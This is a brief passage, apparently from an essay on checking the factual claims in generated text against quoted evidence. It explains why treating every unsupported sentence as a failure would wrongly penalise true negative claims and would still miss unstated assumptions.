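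A developer could close that gap by treating every factual sentence without evidence as a failure. But this would also penalise true statements that no short quotation can establish, such as the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. It would still miss unstated assumptions, such as the one in the survey example.
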